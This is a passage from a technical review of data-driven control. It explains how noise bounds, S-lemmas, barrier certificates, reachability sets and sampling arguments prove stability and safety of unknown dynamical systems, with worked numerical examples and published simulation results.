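The gain −1.5 made the example easy because the closed loop appeared directly in the inequality. For a general system the engineer has to show that every (A, B) satisfying the quadratic matrix inequality also satisfies the Lyapunov condition

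P − (A + BK)P(A + BK)ᵀ > 0,

where P is positive definite. For fixed P and K this condition is also quadratic in A and B. The problem is therefore to decide when one quadratic inequality implies another, over infinitely many systems.

There is a simple way to prove such an implication. Let g ≥ 0 be the noise bound and f > 0 the Lyapunov condition. If some number α ≥ 0, a *multiplier*, makes f − αg positive everywhere, then f is positive wherever g is at least zero. In the example with P = 1 and K = −1.5,

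g = b − 0.5b² − (a − 1.5b)² and f = 1 − (a − 1.5b)².

With α = 1, the squared terms cancel and f − g = 0.5 + 0.5(b − 1)². This is at least 0.5 for any a and b, so f is at least 0.5 on every consistent system, which again limits the closed loop to 0.71.

It is much less obvious that this method always succeeds when the implication is true. Vladimir Yakubovich proved this for ordinary quadratic functions in the 1970s, provided g is strictly positive somewhere, a result called the *S-lemma*. Van Waarde and colleagues prove a version in which the variables are matrices, as A and B are. Substituting L = KP turns the search for P, L and the multiplier into a linear matrix inequality. Standard software either finds a solution, which gives the gain K = LP⁻¹, or reports that none exists.

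For an energy bound, the resulting condition is necessary and sufficient. If the software finds no solution, no gain K and single matrix P satisfy the Lyapunov condition for all consistent systems. One gain might still stabilise them all with a different P for each, a case van Waarde and colleagues leave to future work. Necessity requires g to be strictly positive somewhere, meaning that at least one system satisfies the noise bound with some margin. The engineer can check this by counting the positive eigenvalues of a matrix built from the data. If the check fails, any solution found still gives a valid controller, but finding none no longer rules out a suitable K and P.

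The method is also no longer exact when the noise is bounded sample by sample. Each sample then adds its own inequality, and the natural extension gives each inequality its own multiplier. A solution is still a proof, but the S-lemma does not generally hold for several inequalities at once, so the software may find no controller even when a suitable one exists.

Earlier methods can miss working controllers even for energy bounds. De Persis and Tesi gave a condition for noisy data along with their formulas, and Berberich and colleagues published another in 2020. Van Waarde and colleagues show that neither finds a controller for the three-transition log with an energy bound of 1, although K = −1.5 works. Both older methods also use a matrix with one row per sample, so the computation grows with the log, whereas the inequality from the matrix S-lemma has 3n + m rows regardless of the number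 of samples. In *Stabilization of Nonlinear Systems with State-Dependent Representation*, Li, Huang and Zhao (2025) instead use Petersen's lemma to design a controller for a set of systems consistent with the data, and apply it to nonlinear systems built from a known library of functions.

### What a false bound does

The S-lemma takes the noise bound as given. Van Waarde and colleagues do not consider a false bound in their scalar example, but the algebra extends to one easily. For an assumed energy bound E, the consistent systems satisfy

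(a − 1.5b)² + 0.5(b − 1)² ≤ E − 0.5.

The following calculation uses this inequality to find every gain that stabilises all consistent systems, then applies those gains to the true system, a = b = 1. The actual noise energy is 0.75, so the first three rows assume a false bound.

| Assumed energy bound E | Consistent values of b | Certified gains K | True closed loop under those gains |
|---|---|---|---|
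| 0.40 | none | none | – |
| 0.52 | 0.80 to 1.20 | −2.29 to −0.71 | −1.29 to 0.29 |
| 0.70 | 0.37 to 1.63 | −1.96 to −1.04 | −0.96 to −0.04 |
| 0.75 | 0.29 to 1.71 | −1.92 to −1.08 | −0.92 to −0.08 |
| 1.00 | 0 to 2 | −1.75 to −1.25 | −0.75 to −0.25 |
| 1.50 | −0.41 to 2.41 | none | – |

When E = 0.52, the true system is not among the consistent ones. With the gain K = −2.1, every consistent system has a closed loop between −0.79 and −0.41, so the certificate appears to have a comfortable margin. But the true system's closed loop is 1 − 2.1 = −1.1, so its state changes sign and grows by 10% at every step.

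The engineer can detect the error from the log only if E is below 0.5, because then no linear system fits the data. From 0.5 up to 0.75, the bound is still false, but some systems fit and nothing in the calculation signals a problem. In the part of this range above about 0.67, all the certified gains still stabilise the true system, although the proof no longer guarantees it.

Setting the bound too high is safe but reduces the choice of gains. A bound of 1 leaves a much narrower range than the true value of 0.75, and a bound of 1.5, twice the true value, leaves none. An engineer who gets no controller from a cautious bound has an incentive to lower it until the software returns one. Each reduction widens the range of certified gains, even when it makes the bound false.

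### The price of a loose bound

Van Waarde and colleagues measured how noise affects the method on a simulated unstable system with three states and two inputs. Each log had 20 transitions with random inputs of unit variance, and the disturbances were random vectors with squared length up to ε. For each of six noise levels they generated 100 logs and counted how often the method found a stabilising controller:

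| Limit ε on the squared length of each disturbance | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logs that yielded a controller | 100% | 96% | 90% | 82% | 75% | 73% |

At the highest level, a disturbance could be about 1.5 units long, which is larger than a typical input. In the remaining 27% of logs the method returned no controller, which is the right way to fail. Some of these failures came from replacing the per-sample bound on the disturbances with the energy bound TεI. Random vectors spread evenly through a three-dimensional ball have an average squared component of only ε/5 in any direction, so the assumed energy was about five times the actual energy.

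Their second experiment tests performance on a model of a fighter aircraft with six states and two inputs. The log contains 750 samples taken every hundredth of a second, or 7.5 seconds of flight. The performance measure is the squared H₂ norm, which is the long-run variance of a chosen output when disturbances of unit variance act on every state, so lower is better. With full knowledge of the system, the lowest possible value is 1.000. The disturbances in the log were Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the assumed bound was WWᵀ ≤ 1.35Tσ²I. At σ = 0.005, the controller computed from the log achieved 1.007 on the true system. The value rose to 1.146 at σ = 0.05 and 3.579 at σ = 0.5, and at σ = 1 the method found no controller.

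At σ = 0.5 they then reduced the factor in the bound from 1.35 to 1.22, using the same method, and the cost fell from 3.579 to 2.706. The geometry of the consistent set explains why lowering the bound by only a tenth produced such a large gain. Even the best-fitting model leaves noise energy of about Tσ² unexplained in each direction, so only the rest of the allowance determines how far a consistent system can lie from the best fit. That remainder shrank by more than a third, from about 0.35Tσ² to 0.22Tσ².

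A longer log does not always make up for a loose noise bound. If the excitation per sample stays the same, the unused part of the noise allowance and the information about the system both grow in proportion to the number of samples, T. The set of systems consistent with the data then settles at a fixed size instead of shrinking to a point.

The bounds with factors 1.35 and 1.22 both held for this log. Van Waarde and colleagues knew this because they had generated the noise and could compare it with the bounds. Someone with a log from a real aircraft would need another way to justify 1.22. If the bound were false, the method could certify a controller that does not stabilise the aircraft, just as the false bound of 0.52 allowed the gain −2.1 in the three-transition example.

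### Energy in total or in each direction

Some of this looseness comes from the form of the energy bound, and *A New Noise Model for Data-driven Control* (Huang, Camlibel and van Waarde, 2026) removes part of it. If every disturbance has squared length at most ε, their squared lengths add up to at most Tε. That total is the squared *Frobenius norm* of W, the sum of the squares of its entries. The bound WWᵀ ≤ TεI is weaker because it allows energy of Tε in each direction separately, so with three states the total could reach 3Tε.

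The per-sample set of permitted noise therefore lies inside the Frobenius set, which lies inside the older energy set. The last two are equal only when there is one state, one sample, or no noise. Huang and colleagues report that no tractable exact test is known for the per-sample set. For the Frobenius set, they prove a new S-lemma that again makes the test necessary and sufficient and keeps its size independent of the length of the log.

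The Frobenius bound is hard to combine with the Lyapunov condition because the bound limits all entries of the matrix jointly, while the condition is a matrix inequality that must hold in every direction. But for any one direction, the worst possible error in A and B can be a rank-one matrix, whose Frobenius and spectral norms are equal. So the engineer can replace the Frobenius set with an enclosing set described by a quadratic matrix inequality without making the test stricter.

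The gain comes from subtracting all the noise energy that the best-fitting model cannot explain. Suppose a system has three states, the energy limit is 6, and the best fit leaves unexplained noise with an energy of 1 in each direction. The older test subtracts 1, leaving an allowance of 5 in every direction. The new test subtracts the total of 3, because that noise must have been present whichever system is the true one, and leaves an allowance of 3.

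Huang and colleagues compared the tests on a simulated electrical circuit, trying to prove from noisy data that the circuit is passive, meaning that it never gives out more energy than it has received. They used 100 logs for each of 20 combinations of noise level and log length. The Frobenius test succeeded more often in every case, by 2 to 12 percentage points. With 20 samples and a noise norm of up to 0.3, for example, it succeeded on 34 logs and the older test on 22. The Frobenius test needs no additional assumptions if the engineer already has a per-sample bound or a limit on total energy.

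### Noise without a hard limit

Gaussian noise has no largest value, so no finite bound is certain to hold. An engineer who knows the noise variance σ² can still choose a bound that holds with high probability. With one state and independent disturbances, the noise energy (the sum of the squared disturbances over T samples) divided by σ² follows a chi-squared distribution with T degrees of freedom. For 100 samples, the energy stays below 1.36Tσ² with 99% probability. For 1,000 samples, the factor falls to 1.11 because the average squared disturbance varies less with more samples.

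Per-sample bounds suit Gaussian noise less well. A single limit has to be about 3.9σ to contain all of 100 disturbances with 99% probability. Converting this limit to an energy bound gives 15Tσ², about eleven times the bound calculated directly. The factor grows with more data, because a longer log is more likely to contain an extreme value.

A certificate based on the 99% bound carries a 1% risk that the experiment was unusually noisy and the true system is not in the consistent set. This risk is the δ of the probabilistic guarantees, and it covers only the noise in the recorded data. New disturbances keep arriving during operation, so a stable closed loop keeps the state near the equilibrium but does not bring it to rest. If each step shrinks the state to at most 0.71 of its size and then adds a disturbance of at most ½, the state eventually stays within about 1.7 of zero. Gaussian disturbances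 have no maximum size, so over a long enough time the state will leave any bounded region. A safety claim therefore needs its own assumption about future disturbances, even if the stability proof accounts for those in the log.

Predictive control from recorded windows has guarantees of a similar form. With noisy windows, the weighted sum of past trajectories no longer matches the latest measurements exactly, so the controller adds a correction term and penalises both large corrections and large weights. Berberich and Allgöwer (2024), in *An Overview of Systems-Theoretic Guarantees in Data-Driven Model Predictive Control*, review the results for sensor errors of at most ε̄. With suitable conditions at the end of the prediction horizon, the distance from the target satisfies

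‖x(t) − xˢ‖² ≤ cᵗ‖x(0) − xˢ‖² + β(ε̄),

where xˢ is the target state, c is between 0 and 1, and β is zero without noise and increases with it. The result applies only if ε̄ is small enough. Limits on the outputs, such as a minimum gap to the car in front, need an additional safety margin derived from a bound on the prediction error.

All these calculations assume that the engineer knows a bound on the noise or its variance. Kiani and Lagoa (2026), in *Willems' Fundamental Lemma with Large Noisy Fragmented Dataset*, estimate the noise statistics from the data by searching for the values at which the corrected data best satisfy the linear relations that a system of known order must obey. In a simulation with 10,000 experiments of 30 steps each, they estimated a mean of 1.03 and a second moment of 5.08, where the true values were 1 and 5. The estimate is guaranteed to converge only as the number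 of experiments grows without limit, so it does not provide a bound for a finite log. The method also requires the noise to be independent and identically distributed.

### Fitting a model first

Designing for every system consistent with the data is a direct method, because the engineer never selects one model. For linear systems, this differs little from an indirect method, which does select one, because the consistent set is centred on the least-squares model and the set's size bounds the error. The two approaches differ more for systems that switch between several linear rules, and *Direct vs. Indirect Data-Driven Control* (Vuille, Berger and Jungers, 2026) compares them under noise.

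The test case is a network of agents that try to reach agreement while the connections between them switch among three unknown patterns. Whether they succeed depends on whether a switched system with five states is stable. Each experiment starts from a random state of length 1, runs for one step and records the next state with measurement noise, but not which pattern was active. The aim is to find an upper bound on the fastest rate at which the state can grow under any sequence of patterns. If the bound is below 1, the system is stable.

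The direct method, which builds on the work of Kenanian and colleagues, searches for the quadratic Lyapunov function that shrinks fastest along all the recorded transitions. It then loosens the resulting bound on the rate to allow for noise and for states missing from the data. Because each rule is linear, a bound that holds for most directions cannot fail badly in the rest, and the correction shrinks as more transitions are recorded.

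The indirect method splits the log in half. It fits three matrices to the first half by alternately assigning each transition to the matrix that predicts it best and refitting the matrices by least squares. It then counts how often the fitted model's predictions on the second half miss by more than a set tolerance. For example, if none of 400 held-out predictions misses, the true miss rate is below 0.75% with 95% confidence. Finally, it computes a Lyapunov function for the fitted model and adds allowances for the misses and the noise. The fitting step is not guaranteed to find the right matrices, but the resulting bound is valid even if it doesn't. A poor fit produces many misses and therefore a weak bound.

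With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.001, the indirect method certified stability at 95% confidence with about 800 samples, and the direct method needed about 2,200. Vuille and colleagues then made one disturbance in 250, on average, a thousand times larger. The indirect method still certified the system, but the direct method never did. A log of 800 samples contains about three such outliers, and each typically makes the state appear to more than double in one step. The direct method has to find a function that accounts for every transition, including these. The indirect method discards the 5% of transitions that fit worst while it estimates the matrices, and in the second half the outliers only add a few misses to the count.

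Neither method requires the noise to have a hard limit. Both use a known bound on the probability that a disturbance exceeds a chosen size, and the tightness of that bound depends on what the engineer knows about the noise. For Gaussian noise in five dimensions, a disturbance is longer than 4σ less than 1% of the time. If the engineer knows only the covariance, the best general bound either method gives is Markov's inequality, which guarantees only that such disturbances occur at most 31% of the time.

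Discarding outliers is safe only if they are noise. Suppose the network had a fourth pattern of connections that occurred once in 250 steps and made the state grow. Its transitions could look like the outliers in the experiment, and the fitting step would discard them. The proof excludes this case by assuming a known minimum probability for every rule, which was one third in the experiment. It also assumes independent samples with evenly distributed starting states. An engineer who records a system in ordinary operation may not be able to justify either assumption.

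Vuille and colleagues attribute the direct method's failure with outliers to its present version, which has to satisfy every sample, and suggest variants that could drop some of them. They also improve the direct method for noise of length up to 0.1. The older analysis adds a worst-case allowance for noise that more data does not reduce, and it never certified the test system. Their new analysis relies on a state and its mirror image being equally likely starting points. For at least one of the two, a given disturbance lengthens the next state and so cannot hide growth. With this argument, the direct method certified the same system after about 7,500 samples.

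## How is safety proved when the system is nonlinear?

Air drag grows with the square of a car's speed, so even the cruise-control example is not linear. Much of the linear theory still applies if the engineer knows which functions appear in the equations and lacks only the numbers in front of them. The system then has the form

x⁺ = A·Z(x) + B·W(x)u.

Z(x) is a known list of functions of the state, often called a dictionary. W(x) is a known matrix of functions that describes how the effect of the input depends on the state. A and B are unknown coefficient matrices. For the car's speed, Z(v) = (1, v, v²) and W = 1 are enough, which leaves four unknown coefficients.

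This equation is nonlinear in the state but linear in A and B. The engineer evaluates Z(x) and W(x)u at every recorded step and collects the results in matrices Z₀ and V₀, which replace X₀ and U₀. The log then satisfies X₊ = AZ₀ + BV₀ plus noise, and the rank condition requires Z₀ stacked on V₀ to have full row rank. Four suitable transitions determine the car's four numbers if there is no noise. Otherwise, the systems consistent with the log form the same kind of set as in the linear case.

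If the engineer knows only that the equations are polynomials up to some degree, the list has to contain every product of powers of the states up to that degree. That means 10 functions for three states and degree two, and 1,001 for ten states and degree four. Each function adds a coefficient for every state and requires at least one more transition. With noisy data, each coefficient is also uncertain, so a longer list makes a proof harder to find.

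### What a missing term does

Suppose the true system is x⁺ = 1.2x + x³ + u, but the engineer's list contains only x. The engineer runs three one-step experiments and assumes that the noise is at most 0.001:

| State | Input | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.121 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| −0.1 | 0 | −0.121 |

The model x⁺ = ax + bu fits all three for any a between 1.20 and 1.22 and any b between 0.99 and 1.01. With the controller u = −x, every one of these models shrinks the state to at most 23% of its size at each step, from any starting point. But the real closed loop is 0.2x + x³. It converges from starting states within 0.89 of zero, but from a start of 1 the state goes to 1.2, 1.97 and 8.0. The data did not reveal the cubic term because it contributed only 0.001 at the recorded states, which is within the noise bound.

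If the list had included x³, the rank condition would have failed, because x³ equals 0.01x at all three recorded states. The engineer would then have known to experiment at larger states. For example, a system that starts at 0.5 moves to 0.725, which requires a to be about 1.45, and no model on the short list fits all four experiments.

An engineer can also leave terms out on purpose and bound their size. *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics* (Wooding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) mentions related methods. If the engineer knows that the omitted part is at most |x|³, the range for a widens slightly, to between 1.19 and 1.23, and the proof for u = −x covers only starting points within about 0.87 of zero. This distance is close to the true limit, but the engineer needs a source other than these three experiments for the bound on the omitted part.

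### Finding a safe region

A stable linear closed loop converges from every starting state, but a nonlinear one may be safe only in part of the state space, so the search has to find the safe region along with the controller. *Data-driven design of safe control for polynomial systems* (Luppi, Bisoffi and colleagues, 2021) does this for systems whose listed functions are all polynomials. It works in continuous time, where ẋ, the rate at which the state changes, replaces x⁺.

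Luppi and colleagues start from a bound on the noise in each sample. The set of systems consistent with the data then has an awkward shape, so they enclose it in a matrix ellipsoid, using one multiplier per sample, and make the ellipsoid as small as their method allows. The rank condition guarantees that this step has a solution.

The region they look for is the set where some polynomial h(x) is at most zero. The closed loop cannot leave it if h is falling everywhere on the boundary, where h = 0. Writing ∇h for the gradient of h, they require

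ℓ(x)h(x) + ∇h(x)·ẋ + ε ≤ 0 at every x,

where ε is a small positive margin and ℓ is any polynomial. On the boundary the first term vanishes, so h falls at a rate of at least ε. Inside the region ℓ can take either sign, so h may rise there as long as it does not cross zero.

A one-dimensional case shows how ℓ helps. Let ẋ = ax³ + u, where the data place a between 0.8 and 1.2, and let u = −2x. The candidate region runs from −1 to 1, so h = x² − 1 and ∇h·ẋ = 2ax⁴ − 4x². That expression is positive for large x, but with ℓ = 1.6 − 2.4x² and ε = 0.1 the left-hand side becomes

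(2a − 2.4)x⁴ − 1.5,

which is negative for every x and every a up to 1.2. The region is therefore invariant for all the consistent systems. A certificate for the whole line is impossible with this controller, because if a is 1.2 the state runs away from any start beyond about 1.29.

With many coefficients, nobody can check the consistent systems one by one. Let M₀ be the centre of the ellipsoid, P a matrix that describes its size and shape, and r(x) the vector Z(x) stacked on W(x)K(x), where u = K(x) is the controller. The condition for the whole ellipsoid is

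ℓh + ε + ∇h·M₀r + ½η|Pr|² + |∇h|²/(2η) ≤ 0 at every x.

The term M₀r is the rate of change that the central system predicts. Any other system in the ellipsoid can add at most |∇h|·|Pr| to ∇h·ẋ, and the last two terms together are at least that large for any positive η. The solver chooses η, which may be a polynomial in x, to keep those two terms small.

The last step is to check that an inequality between polynomials holds at every x, which is intractable in general. Luppi and colleagues replace it with a stronger condition, that a polynomial (or here a matrix of polynomials) be a *sum of squares*. For example, 2x² − 2x + 1 can't be negative because it equals (x − 1)² + x². The search for such a decomposition reduces to finding a matrix with no negative eigenvalues, which standard software does efficiently for moderate sizes. For a single polynomial of degree four, this matrix has 10 rows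 when the system has three states and 231 when it has twenty. Some polynomials are never negative but aren't sums of squares, such as x⁴y² + x²y⁴ − 3x²y² + 1, so a failed search doesn't show that the region is unsafe.

More conditions of the same type keep the region inside the limits the engineer has set and make it contain an ellipsoid around the desired operating point, which the program enlarges as far as it can. The conditions multiply unknowns together, such as ℓ by h and the gradient of h by K, but the software can handle only unknowns that enter linearly. Luppi and colleagues therefore alternate between holding h fixed while solving for the controller and the multipliers, and holding those fixed while improving h. They stop when the ellipsoid barely grows. This procedure may miss the largest possible region, but every region it returns satisfies all the conditions. It also needs a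 first guess for h, which they take from a Lyapunov function computed from a separate small experiment near the operating point.

### The two-car platoon

Luppi and colleagues tested the method on a simulated platoon of two cars. The state is the front car's speed x₁, the rear car's speed x₂ and the distance x₃ between them, and the inputs are the forces on the two cars divided by their masses. Both speeds must stay between 0 and 22.2 metres per second. The distance must be at least 5 metres plus 0.2 seconds times the rear car's speed, and at most 10 metres so that the rear car still benefits from reduced air drag.

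The log had 1,000 samples with disturbances of at most 0.001, and the list was (x₁, x₂, x₃, x₁², x₂²). The program returned a degree-four polynomial h and a controller for both cars. The certified region lay within the limits and was similar in size to the one the same approach found with the true equations. Simulated trajectories that started just outside the region entered it and stayed there.

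The proof requires measurements of ẋ, which most sensors do not provide. An engineer could estimate acceleration from successive speed readings. But if each reading is off by up to 0.01 metres per second and the readings are 0.1 seconds apart, the estimate can be off by 0.2 metres per second squared, which is 200 times the noise bound in the test.

The proof also establishes invariance only when nothing disturbs the car, even though the data contain disturbances. Luppi and colleagues show that the margin ε keeps the region invariant under disturbances of length up to √ω if |∇h| is at most ε/√ω everywhere on the boundary. They describe how to add this requirement to the program but leave it out for simplicity. In the test, ε is 0.01 and √ω is 0.001, so the requirement would limit |∇h| to at most 10.

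The platoon's list is also missing a term. Each simulated car has a constant friction of 0.005 newtons per kilogram, but the list has no constant function. The friction is five times the noise bound, so strictly speaking the theorem does not apply to these cars. This had no apparent effect in the simulations, since the friction is tiny compared with the other forces.

The large accelerations the controller requires are a bigger obstacle to using it. At the intended operating point, a speed of 8.5 metres per second and a distance of 8 metres, the published formula gives accelerations of about 33 metres per second squared for the front car and 63 for the rear one, more than three and six times gravity. Luppi and colleagues give a further sum-of-squares condition that limits the input, but the program for the platoon does not include it.

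### Computing the reachable states

An alternative to searching for a barrier is to compute, one step at a time, all the states that the consistent systems could reach, and check that none is unsafe. In 2021, Amr Alanwar and colleagues developed a way to do this from noisy data. Their method represents sets of states as *zonotopes*. A zonotope has a centre c and several generators gᵢ, and contains every point c + β₁g₁ + β₂g₂ + … with each βᵢ between −1 and 1. A *matrix zonotope* has the same form, but its centre and generators are matrices instead of vectors.

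If every disturbance lies in a known zonotope, the matrix W of all disturbances in the log lies in a matrix zonotope. For a linear system, the engineer subtracts this set from X₊ and multiplies by a right inverse of the stacked data matrix. The result is a matrix zonotope that contains every consistent [A B]. For the three experiments with the missing cubic term, this calculation gives a = 1.21 ± 0.01 and b = 1 ± 0.01. The engineer then multiplies this set of systems by the current set of states and inputs and adds the disturbance zonotope to get a set that contains every possible next state. For polynomial systems, the engineer uses the list of functions in place of the state.

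This method needs no Lyapunov or barrier function, but its bounds can also be loose. The product of a matrix zonotope and a zonotope is not generally a zonotope, so each step has to enclose it in a larger one, and the excess can build up. The matrix zonotope also has one generator for each noise direction in each sample, or 300 for a three-state system with 100 samples. The safety proof covers as many steps as the engineer computes, and it extends to all later steps if the computed set falls back inside an earlier one.

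When no list of functions is available, Alanwar and colleagues fit a linear model and treat its error as an additional disturbance. They use the log to measure how large the error is at the recorded points, and a known Lipschitz constant to limit how much it can change between them.

Suppose the true closed loop takes the state x to 0.2x + x³, and the engineer models it as 0.35x. The engineer has noise-free records at every multiple of 0.1 from −0.5 to 0.5, and the largest recorded mismatch between the model and the true system is 0.05. If the engineer knows that the true function's slope is at most 0.95 in magnitude in this range, the mismatch can change at a rate of at most 0.95 + 0.35 = 1.3. Every state in the range is within 0.05 of a record, so the mismatch is at most 0.05 + 1.3 · 0.05 = 0.115. From any state between −0.5 and 0.5, the next state therefore lies between −0.29 and 0.29,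 so the system never leaves the original range. Repeating the calculation gives smaller ranges, but they never shrink below about ±0.18, even though the real state converges to zero.

This certificate still holds with the cubic term that made the short list fail, because the Lipschitz constant bounds whatever the linear model leaves out. But it requires records that cover the whole range.

### Certificates from very short logs

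When the list is complete and the data are free of noise, very few samples are enough for a nonlinear system. *TRUST* (Gardner, Nejati and colleagues, 2025) presents a web tool for this case. The user uploads one trajectory, enters the list of monomials and specifies boxes of starting and unsafe states. The tool then searches for a controller together with a barrier certificate of the form Z(x)ᵀPZ(x), using a version of De Persis and Tesi's substitution in which the matrix G depends on the state. The method requires only Z₀, which does not include the inputs, to have full row rank, so it may find a controller even when the data do not determine A and B.

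Gardner and colleagues ran it on 17 safety problems with 8 to 20 samples each. The nonlinear ones had two or three states and took far longer than linear problems of the same size:

| Safety problem | States | Samples | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| DC motor, linear | 2 | 15 | 0.5 |
| Predator and prey | 2 | 12 | 51 |
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | 15 | 346 |
| Lorenz system, discrete time | 3 | 12 | 949 |
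| Academic example, linear | 8 | 20 | 1,009 |

The times are for continuous-time versions, except in the Lorenz case. For the Van der Pol model, the paper lists exactly three functions, all of which appear in the true equations. A user who knew only that the degree was at most three would have to list nine functions, even without a constant. The tool automatically checks the rank of the data, but it checks only the listed functions, so the data can pass even when the list is missing a term from the true equations.

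Wooding and colleagues also start from a complete list and a noise-free trajectory, but relax the barrier condition. An ordinary barrier certificate must never rise, but a *k-inductive* certificate B may rise by up to ε in a single step, as long as it is no higher after k steps than it was before them. If B is at most 0 at every starting state and above (k − 1)ε at every unsafe one, the system is still safe, because B can rise at most k − 1 times before it must return to 0 or below.

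One approach uses a small neural network as the certificate function B. Training adjusts the network until it meets the conditions at sampled states. A solver then searches the whole state region for a violation, using the equations reconstructed from the log. If it finds one, training resumes with extra samples near that point. The solver can handle sines and exponentials, so neither the system nor the certificate has to be polynomial.

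The main test system has two states and includes sine, cosine and exponential terms. The list had six functions, and the log was a single trajectory of length seven. With k = 2 and ε = 0.1, a network with four hidden nodes failed the first check. The procedure then added 20 points around the counterexample, and the network passed the second check. The same network did not satisfy the ordinary condition, so the relaxation helped with this candidate, although another function might have satisfied the ordinary condition. A polynomial system with five listed functions took seven rounds.

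The method verifies an existing closed loop and does not design a controller. Its solver checks every state in the region, but only for the reconstructed equations. As in the linear case, the assumed form fits a minimum-length log perfectly even if it is wrong, and these logs had at most one transition more than the minimum.

### Noise with known averages

Nonlinear systems with Gaussian noise have no barrier that never rises, since a single large disturbance can raise it by any amount. Lavaei (2025), in *Data-Driven Stochastic Control*, instead limits how much the barrier rises on average. In the simplest version, B is never negative, is at most η at the starting states and at least δ at the unsafe ones, and its expected value rises by at most ψ per step. The probability of reaching an unsafe state within T steps is then at most

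(η + ψT)/δ.

For example, if η = 2, δ = 100 and ψ = 0.06, the risk over 100 steps is at most 8%. The bound grows with the number of steps, T, so it eventually reaches 100% and is no longer informative. For a barrier xᵀPx and noise with mean zero and covariance Σ, the noise contributes the trace of PΣ to ψ.

The engineer must know the list of functions and upper bounds on the mean and covariance of the noise, but doesn't need a hard limit on its size. The data come from many runs with the same starting state and the same sequence of inputs, so only the noise differs. With enough runs, the average squared noise at each step is close to its expected value, and this average replaces the worst case in the consistent set. Lavaei derives the number of runs needed for Gaussian noise. Other distributions also require a bound on the fourth moment, which measures how heavy the tails are.

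Lavaei tested the method in simulation on two chaotic systems and a spacecraft, each with three states:

| System | Runs | Steps per run | Guaranteed probability of safety | Steps covered | Confidence in the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lorenz | 77 | 10 | 92% | 100 | 99.5% |
| Chen | 328 | 7 | 95% | 100 | 99.97% |
| Spacecraft | 1,283 | 8 | 93% | 20 | 96% |

In the spacecraft example, designing for the average squared disturbance instead of the worst case made it possible to find a controller. With disturbances between −0.15 and 0.15 on each axis, a worst-case design has to allow for a squared disturbance of at least 0.0225 in every direction, and Lavaei found no controller that way. If the disturbances are spread uniformly over that range, their variance is only 0.0075. Adding 0.01 for sampling error gives an allowance of 0.0175, with which Lavaei did find a controller. This approach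 leaves a risk of up to 7% over 20 steps. It also requires restarting the spacecraft 1,283 times in exactly the same state, which is much easier in a simulator than in orbit.

### Order in place of equations

Some systems can be proved safe without a list of functions. A system is *monotone* if it preserves order, meaning that when every component of one state is at least as large as the same component of another, the same holds for their next states. Species that help each other can form a monotone system, since more of any species now means no fewer of any species later. A predator-prey system is not monotone, because more predators now means fewer prey later.

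In a monotone system, a recorded trajectory is an upper bound on every trajectory that starts at or below it. *Trajectory-Based Safety of Monotone Systems* (Galarza-Jimenez, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) uses this property to construct a barrier. For any state x, the *dominance function* is 1/(t + 1), where t is the last time the recorded state was at least as large as x. Suppose a recorded population falls through 9, 8, 7, 6.2, 5.5 and 4.9, and continues to fall. For a population of 5, the last such time is t = 4, so the function is 1/5. Since 5 is below the recorded 5.5, which fell to 4.9, a population of 5 can be at most 4.9 one step later. The last time is then at least 5, so the function falls to 1/6 or less.

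A dominance function therefore never increases along any trajectory, and neither does a sum of such functions with non-negative weights, so the third barrier condition, which normally requires knowing f, holds automatically. The engineer only has to choose weights for which the sum separates the starting states from the unsafe ones. Dominance functions are monotone, so checking the corners of a box covers every state inside it.

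Galarza-Jimenez and colleagues verified a simulated model of five mutually beneficial species from two trajectories of 400 steps each, in 7.3 seconds. The populations started between 4 and 6. The unsafe set contained the states with all five populations at or below 2, or all five at or above 8, so the proof does not rule out a single species falling below 2. Neither trajectory had to be safe or satisfy a rank condition. Two trajectories were enough data, but the number of boxes to check grows exponentially with the number of species.

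They also prove that every safe monotone system has a barrier built from dominance functions, provided there are no disturbances and the unsafe set has a suitable shape. That barrier may require infinitely many trajectories, so the result does not guarantee that the few an engineer has will be enough.

The engineer must know in advance that the system is monotone. The verification method also requires a bound on how far the system can move from its last recorded state, because the dominance function depends on what the trajectory does after the recording stops. If disturbances act on the system, the engineer also needs Lipschitz constants for the dynamics and a bound on the size of the disturbances. The method widens each recorded trajectory to allow for the disturbances, and this allowance keeps growing with time unless the system draws nearby states together.

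## What can sampling prove when the system's structure is unknown?

An engineer who knows nothing about the form of the equations can still run the closed loop many times and count the failures. Suppose every run of the car lasts 100 seconds and begins in a random state from one fixed distribution, independently of the other runs. If a run fails with probability p, then N runs all succeed with probability (1 − p)^N. When p is ε or more, this is at most (1 − ε)^N, so the engineer chooses N large enough to bring it down to a tolerated risk β:

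N ≥ ln β / ln(1 − ε)

After that many runs without a failure, the engineer can claim with confidence 1 − β that the failure rate is below ε, called the *violation level*. At 95% confidence, N runs without a failure limit the failure rate to about 3/N, because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − ε) is close to −ε when ε is small. So 300 runs support a claim of 1%, and a claim of one in a million takes about three million runs. At 100 seconds each, those runs would take nine and a half years.

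The bound assumes nothing about the car's dynamics. If an irregularity in the dynamics caused more than 3/N of all runs to fail, at least one of the N sampled runs would probably have failed.

The engineer can still bound the failure rate if some runs fail. The upper limit is the rate at which seeing that many failures or fewer would have probability β. One failure in N runs raises the 95% limit from 3/N to about 4.7/N, and two raise it to about 6.3/N. *Data-Driven Neural Certificate Synthesis* (Rickard, Abate and Margellos, 2025) uses this binomial bound as a benchmark for more elaborate methods.

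The confidence level applies to one test of one controller. Suppose an engineer tests 20 controllers for 299 runs each, and every controller has a true failure rate of 1%. Each has a 5% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Dividing β by 20 keeps that chance below 5% and only roughly doubles the number of runs per controller, to 597. Wu and colleagues make a similar objection to a published method that reuses one confidence level at several stages of inference without dividing it among them.

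### Choosing a certificate from the same samples

An engineer who fits a barrier certificate to data is in effect testing infinitely many candidates. If B is a weighted sum of 15 functions, some choice of weights will make B meet the barrier conditions on almost any ten transitions, whether or not the system is safe. The 3/N rule does not apply to such a B, because the engineer chose the weights so that B would pass on those samples. Wu and colleagues suspect this kind of gap in several published certificates for random systems. These certificates apply Chebyshev's inequality to a function selected from the data, but the inequality is a bound for a function fixed in advance.

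The *scenario approach* accounts for the choice. In the form that Samari and colleagues give, d is the list of v unknown weights and h(x, d) measures by how much the certificate's conditions fail at the state x. The engineer draws N independent states and solves

minimise μ subject to h(xᵢ, d) ≤ μ for i = 1, …, N.

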